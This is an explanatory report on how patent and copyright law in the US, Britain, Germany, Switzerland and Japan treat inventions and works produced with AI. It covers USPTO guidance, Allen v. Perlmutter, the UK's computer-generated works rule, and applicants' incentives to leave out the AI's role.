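The guidance on plants suggests that reading the design would not be enough. To patent a new plant variety, a person must have contributed to creating the plant and noticed that it was unique. But this requirement comes from a separate part of the Patent Act, so it may not apply to containers.

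Lawyers disagree about how much changed in 2025. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call the new guidance a significant policy shift. Rich and Borella (2025) note that the new guidance and the earlier guidance rest on the same Federal Circuit rulings, and attribute the difference to a change of administration. They compare it to a "point of emphasis" in sport, where the rules stay the same but referees watch for different things. They say the Office wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

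Rich and Borella are right that the law is the same, but the new test is worded more strictly in one respect. A chemist who designed only half of a molecule could have passed the 2024 test, but the 2025 test requires her to have conceived all of it. She will probably still get her patent, because the Office presumes that the inventors named on the form are the right ones, though a court might apply the wording more strictly.

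Garg and Chagoya Cortés still treated the 2025 guidance as current in March 2026, and the Office does not appear to have changed it since.

Squires also said that the Office will not let an applicant keep the filing date of a foreign application that names an AI tool as the sole inventor. If the foreign application names both a person and a machine, the American form must list only the person. A firm that filed first in South Africa, which lets applicants name a machine, and named only its AI system could lose that filing date in the United States. Anything published between the two filings could then count against its American application.

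### What the US Copyright Office protects

The U.S. Copyright Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* in January 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright. The Office concluded that existing law could deal with AI and that Congress did not need to change it. Using AI to assist human creativity does not affect copyright protection, but purely AI-generated material has none. The Office also rejected a separate right for such material, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Government Report Addresses Copyrightability of AI Works*.

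A person can still hold copyright in parts of a work that contains AI-generated material. If an illustrator gives an AI system her own drawing and asks for a coloured version, she holds copyright in the parts of her drawing that remain visible. Someone who arranges generated pictures into a comic and writes the captions may hold copyright in the captions and the arrangement, and someone who creatively repaints part of a generated picture may hold copyright in the changes.

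This protection can be thin. The maker of the comic could stop a rival from reprinting it, but probably not from printing one of the generated pictures on a T-shirt.

The Office's most disputed conclusion is that prompts alone do not give the user enough control to be the author. A prompt works rather like a client's instructions to a painter. The client may describe the scene in great detail, but the painter still decides how each part of it looks, so the client is not the author.

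The Office limited this conclusion to the technology generally available at the time, and some tools give users more control. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) highlights one of the Office's examples, a tool that lets the user choose and place individual elements of a work. The AI system resembles a hired painter less as the user makes more of these choices.

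### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen is asking a court to reject the Copyright Office's view of prompts. In 2022 he used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art award at a state fair. Unlike Thaler, he named himself as the author. Bloomberg Law's *Artist Sues for Copyright Protection After Using 624 AI Prompts* (2024) reports that he entered 624 prompts and that he says he chose the picture's colours, style and era.

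The Office refused to register the picture, and Allen sued in the federal court in Colorado in September 2024. In April 2025 he hired Thaler's lawyer, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. On 25 August 2025 he asked Judge William Martinez to decide the case without a trial, comparing his use of AI to using a camera. Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting him, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*.

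The U.S. Copyright Office asked for judgment in its favour on 16 January 2026. Its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Allen edited the Midjourney image in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software before submitting it. The Office agreed that he had added some creative work of his own, and it would have registered that part if he had disclaimed the Midjourney image. Allen refused, so the case is mainly about who, if anyone, is the author of that image.

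The Office argues that Allen supplied ideas and then chose his favourite from several results. Copyright does not protect ideas, and in the Office's view it does not matter how much effort he put into the prompts. The Office also cites Midjourney's documentation as evidence that prompts cannot control the details of a picture. It further argues that Allen cannot make the image his own by adopting it afterwards. Thaler's lawyers had said a person could do this with a lucky accident.

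Allen has a better case than Thaler had, because the photography rulings favour the person who operates a device, and Allen claims to be that person. But Midjourney offered him a set of different images to choose from, which suggests that his prompts left much of the picture unspecified. He can answer that photographers also take fifty shots and keep one. However, a photographer has usually chosen the subject, angle and moment of each shot, while Allen could only describe what he wanted and try again. Hundreds of attempts may have brought the picture closer to his idea, and the court would have to decide whether that amounts to control.

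A court in China has already accepted a similar argument. According to the UK government, the court ruled in *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun* that a man who made an image with generative AI had determined some of its details through his prompts, and that another person had infringed his copyright by sharing it.

No ruling in Allen's case appears to have been published by early December 2026. Any ruling may be narrow. Martinez is reviewing the Office's decision using the Office's own file, and the Office's lawyers argue that he should defer to its findings about how much Allen controlled. He could uphold the refusal on that basis without deciding that prompts can never make someone an author.

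### Who owns code written by AI?

Copyright in AI output is probably worth more money in software than in art. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) puts the share of Google's new code generated by AI at 75%, up from 25% in 2024. Software companies depend on copyright when they license programs, and investors count it when they value the companies. Guadamuz argues that if AI output never had copyright, one of the world's most profitable industries would now be largely in the public domain. He doubts the premise, and notes that the cases people usually cite for it are all American.

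Under the Copyright Office's approach, a programmer who asks an AI for a billing system and accepts whatever comes back probably has no American copyright in the generated code. But she may own the parts she rewrites, and perhaps the way she selects and arranges the rest. Her employer can also keep the source code secret and bind its customers by contract, though neither measure helps much once the code has leaked to a stranger who never signed anything. Open-source projects publish their code, so they cannot use secrecy, and they rely on copyright to enforce their licences.

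### Britain's rule on works without a human author

In the UK, unlike in the US, someone who only writes a prompt could own the copyright in the whole of the resulting work. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives 50 years of protection to text, pictures and music that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". The law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, and the UK government thinks that for a general-purpose AI system this will usually be whoever typed the prompt.

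When Parliament debated the rule, the minister responsible, Lord Young, said it would let people invest in AI systems "with confidence". The drafters also wanted to cover weather maps and statistical data. The government now doubts that these reasons still apply, because generating a work costs very little and other rights probably protect most collections of data.

The rule also covers only "original" works, which British courts now define as their author's own intellectual creation, showing the author's personal touch. It is hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that definition, and no court has resolved the problem. The government thinks a court would find some way to apply the rule, because Parliament clearly meant it to have an effect, but it is unclear how.

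In a consultation that ended in February 2025, 78% of the online respondents who answered on this point opposed keeping the rule. That figure is weak evidence of public opinion, because many responses followed template letters from campaign groups. AI companies' lack of interest in the rule is more telling. OpenAI said that removing it would not affect the company, which claims no copyright in its systems' output. But 41% of those who answered a question about their own organisation expected some harm from removal, and their most common worry was confusion.

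In March 2026 the UK government proposed to remove the rule on computer-generated works, while continuing to monitor how people use it. RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* calls removal likely, but the rule is still in force and there appears to be no bill to repeal it. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, wrote to ask which minister was now in charge of AI and copyright. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), does not mention computer-generated works, so repeal does not seem urgent.

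Repeal would affect generated text and pictures most. Works that people make with AI as a tool would keep their copyright. So would recordings and films, which British law protects even if they involve no human creativity, such as a recording of birdsong. If an AI system generated a whole song, the recording's producer could still stop people from copying the recording, but perhaps not from singing the tune.

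### Has Japan changed its patent law?

The studies and discussions that followed the Tokyo District Court's ruling do not appear to have led to any new law, so a Japanese applicant still has to name a human inventor.

### One container in four countries

Suppose an engineer at a packaging firm asks the firm's AI system for a container that stacks without plastic rings, reads the results and sees that one of the designs would work. The design is new and not obvious, so the only possible obstacle to a patent is whom the application names as inventor. The firm could name the AI system, the system's owner, the engineer or nobody.

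| Inventor named | United States | Britain | Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Nobody | Refusal, though no court has ruled on a blank form | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| The owner, who says the AI did it all | Probably refusal; no court has decided | Refusal | Depends on the wording | Probably refusal; no court has decided |
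| The engineer | Probably accepted; no court has decided whether she is the inventor | Probably accepted; no court has decided whether she is the inventor | Probably accepted; no court has decided whether she is the inventor | Probably accepted; no court has decided whether she is the inventor |

The owner fails in Britain because his explanation contradicts the name on the form, as Thaler's did in 2025. An American examiner would at first presume that the owner was the inventor, but could hardly continue to after reading that he had conceived nothing. In Germany his form would be rejected if he added that the AI system had created the container, but accepted if he wrote that he had caused the system to generate it. A rival could still dispute in court that he had influenced the result. In Switzerland owning the system is not enough, and he did none of the other things for which the court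 accepted Thaler as the inventor.

The engineer would have little trouble at any of the four offices, but her legal position varies by country. It looks best in Germany, where starting the search and selecting from its results might both count as a significant influence. In Switzerland it helps that she recognised the invention, but the court relied on several contributions together, and hers differ slightly from Thaler's. No British court has said what a person who uses AI as a tool must do to be the inventor.

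Her position is weakest in the United States. The task she typed in was a general goal, which does not count as conception, so she would have to rely on having recognised a finished design. She could improve her chances by developing that design further. If she tested the container, found that it slipped when wet and reshaped the bulges on its wall to improve the grip, she would have conceived at least that improvement. The firm should then claim the improved wall, a narrower claim than one covering the original idea but much easier to defend.

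The American rule is the same for design patents, which protect how a product looks, so the firm could not avoid the problem by patenting the container's appearance.

### Why silence pays, and when it stops paying

Patent offices seldom ask who really made an invention because they have no practical way to find out. An examiner sees only a form and a technical description, and neither shows who had the idea. Checking would mean interviewing staff and reading laboratory notes for every application, although most patents never lead to a dispute. The US Copyright Office has the same difficulty, since it examines about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it.

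Applicants therefore benefit from not mentioning the AI's role, as Thaler's British cases showed. If the packaging firm's owner named himself as the inventor and didn't mention the AI, he would probably get his patent in all four countries, although he had contributed no more than before.

He would be taking a risk, mainly in the United States. If he sued a competitor for copying the container, the competitor could argue that the patent was invalid because he had not invented anything. The competitor could also demand the firm's emails and its records of what the AI system produced, and question him and the engineer under oath. American law usually lets an owner save a patent by correcting an honest mistake about the inventor. But the new name must be that of a person who invented the container, and no such person exists if the machine did all the work.

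Naming a false inventor is safer in Britain and Japan, where a competitor with no right to the invention cannot challenge the patent on that ground. The engineer might have such a right, but if no human invented the container, perhaps nobody has one. Competitors can still argue that the container was obvious or already known.

Records help honest applicants too. A log showing that the AI system proposed a smooth wall, together with the engineer's dated sketches of a better one, would be good evidence that she conceived the improvement. If the firm deletes the log, it may have only her memory to rely on when somebody challenges the patent ten years later.
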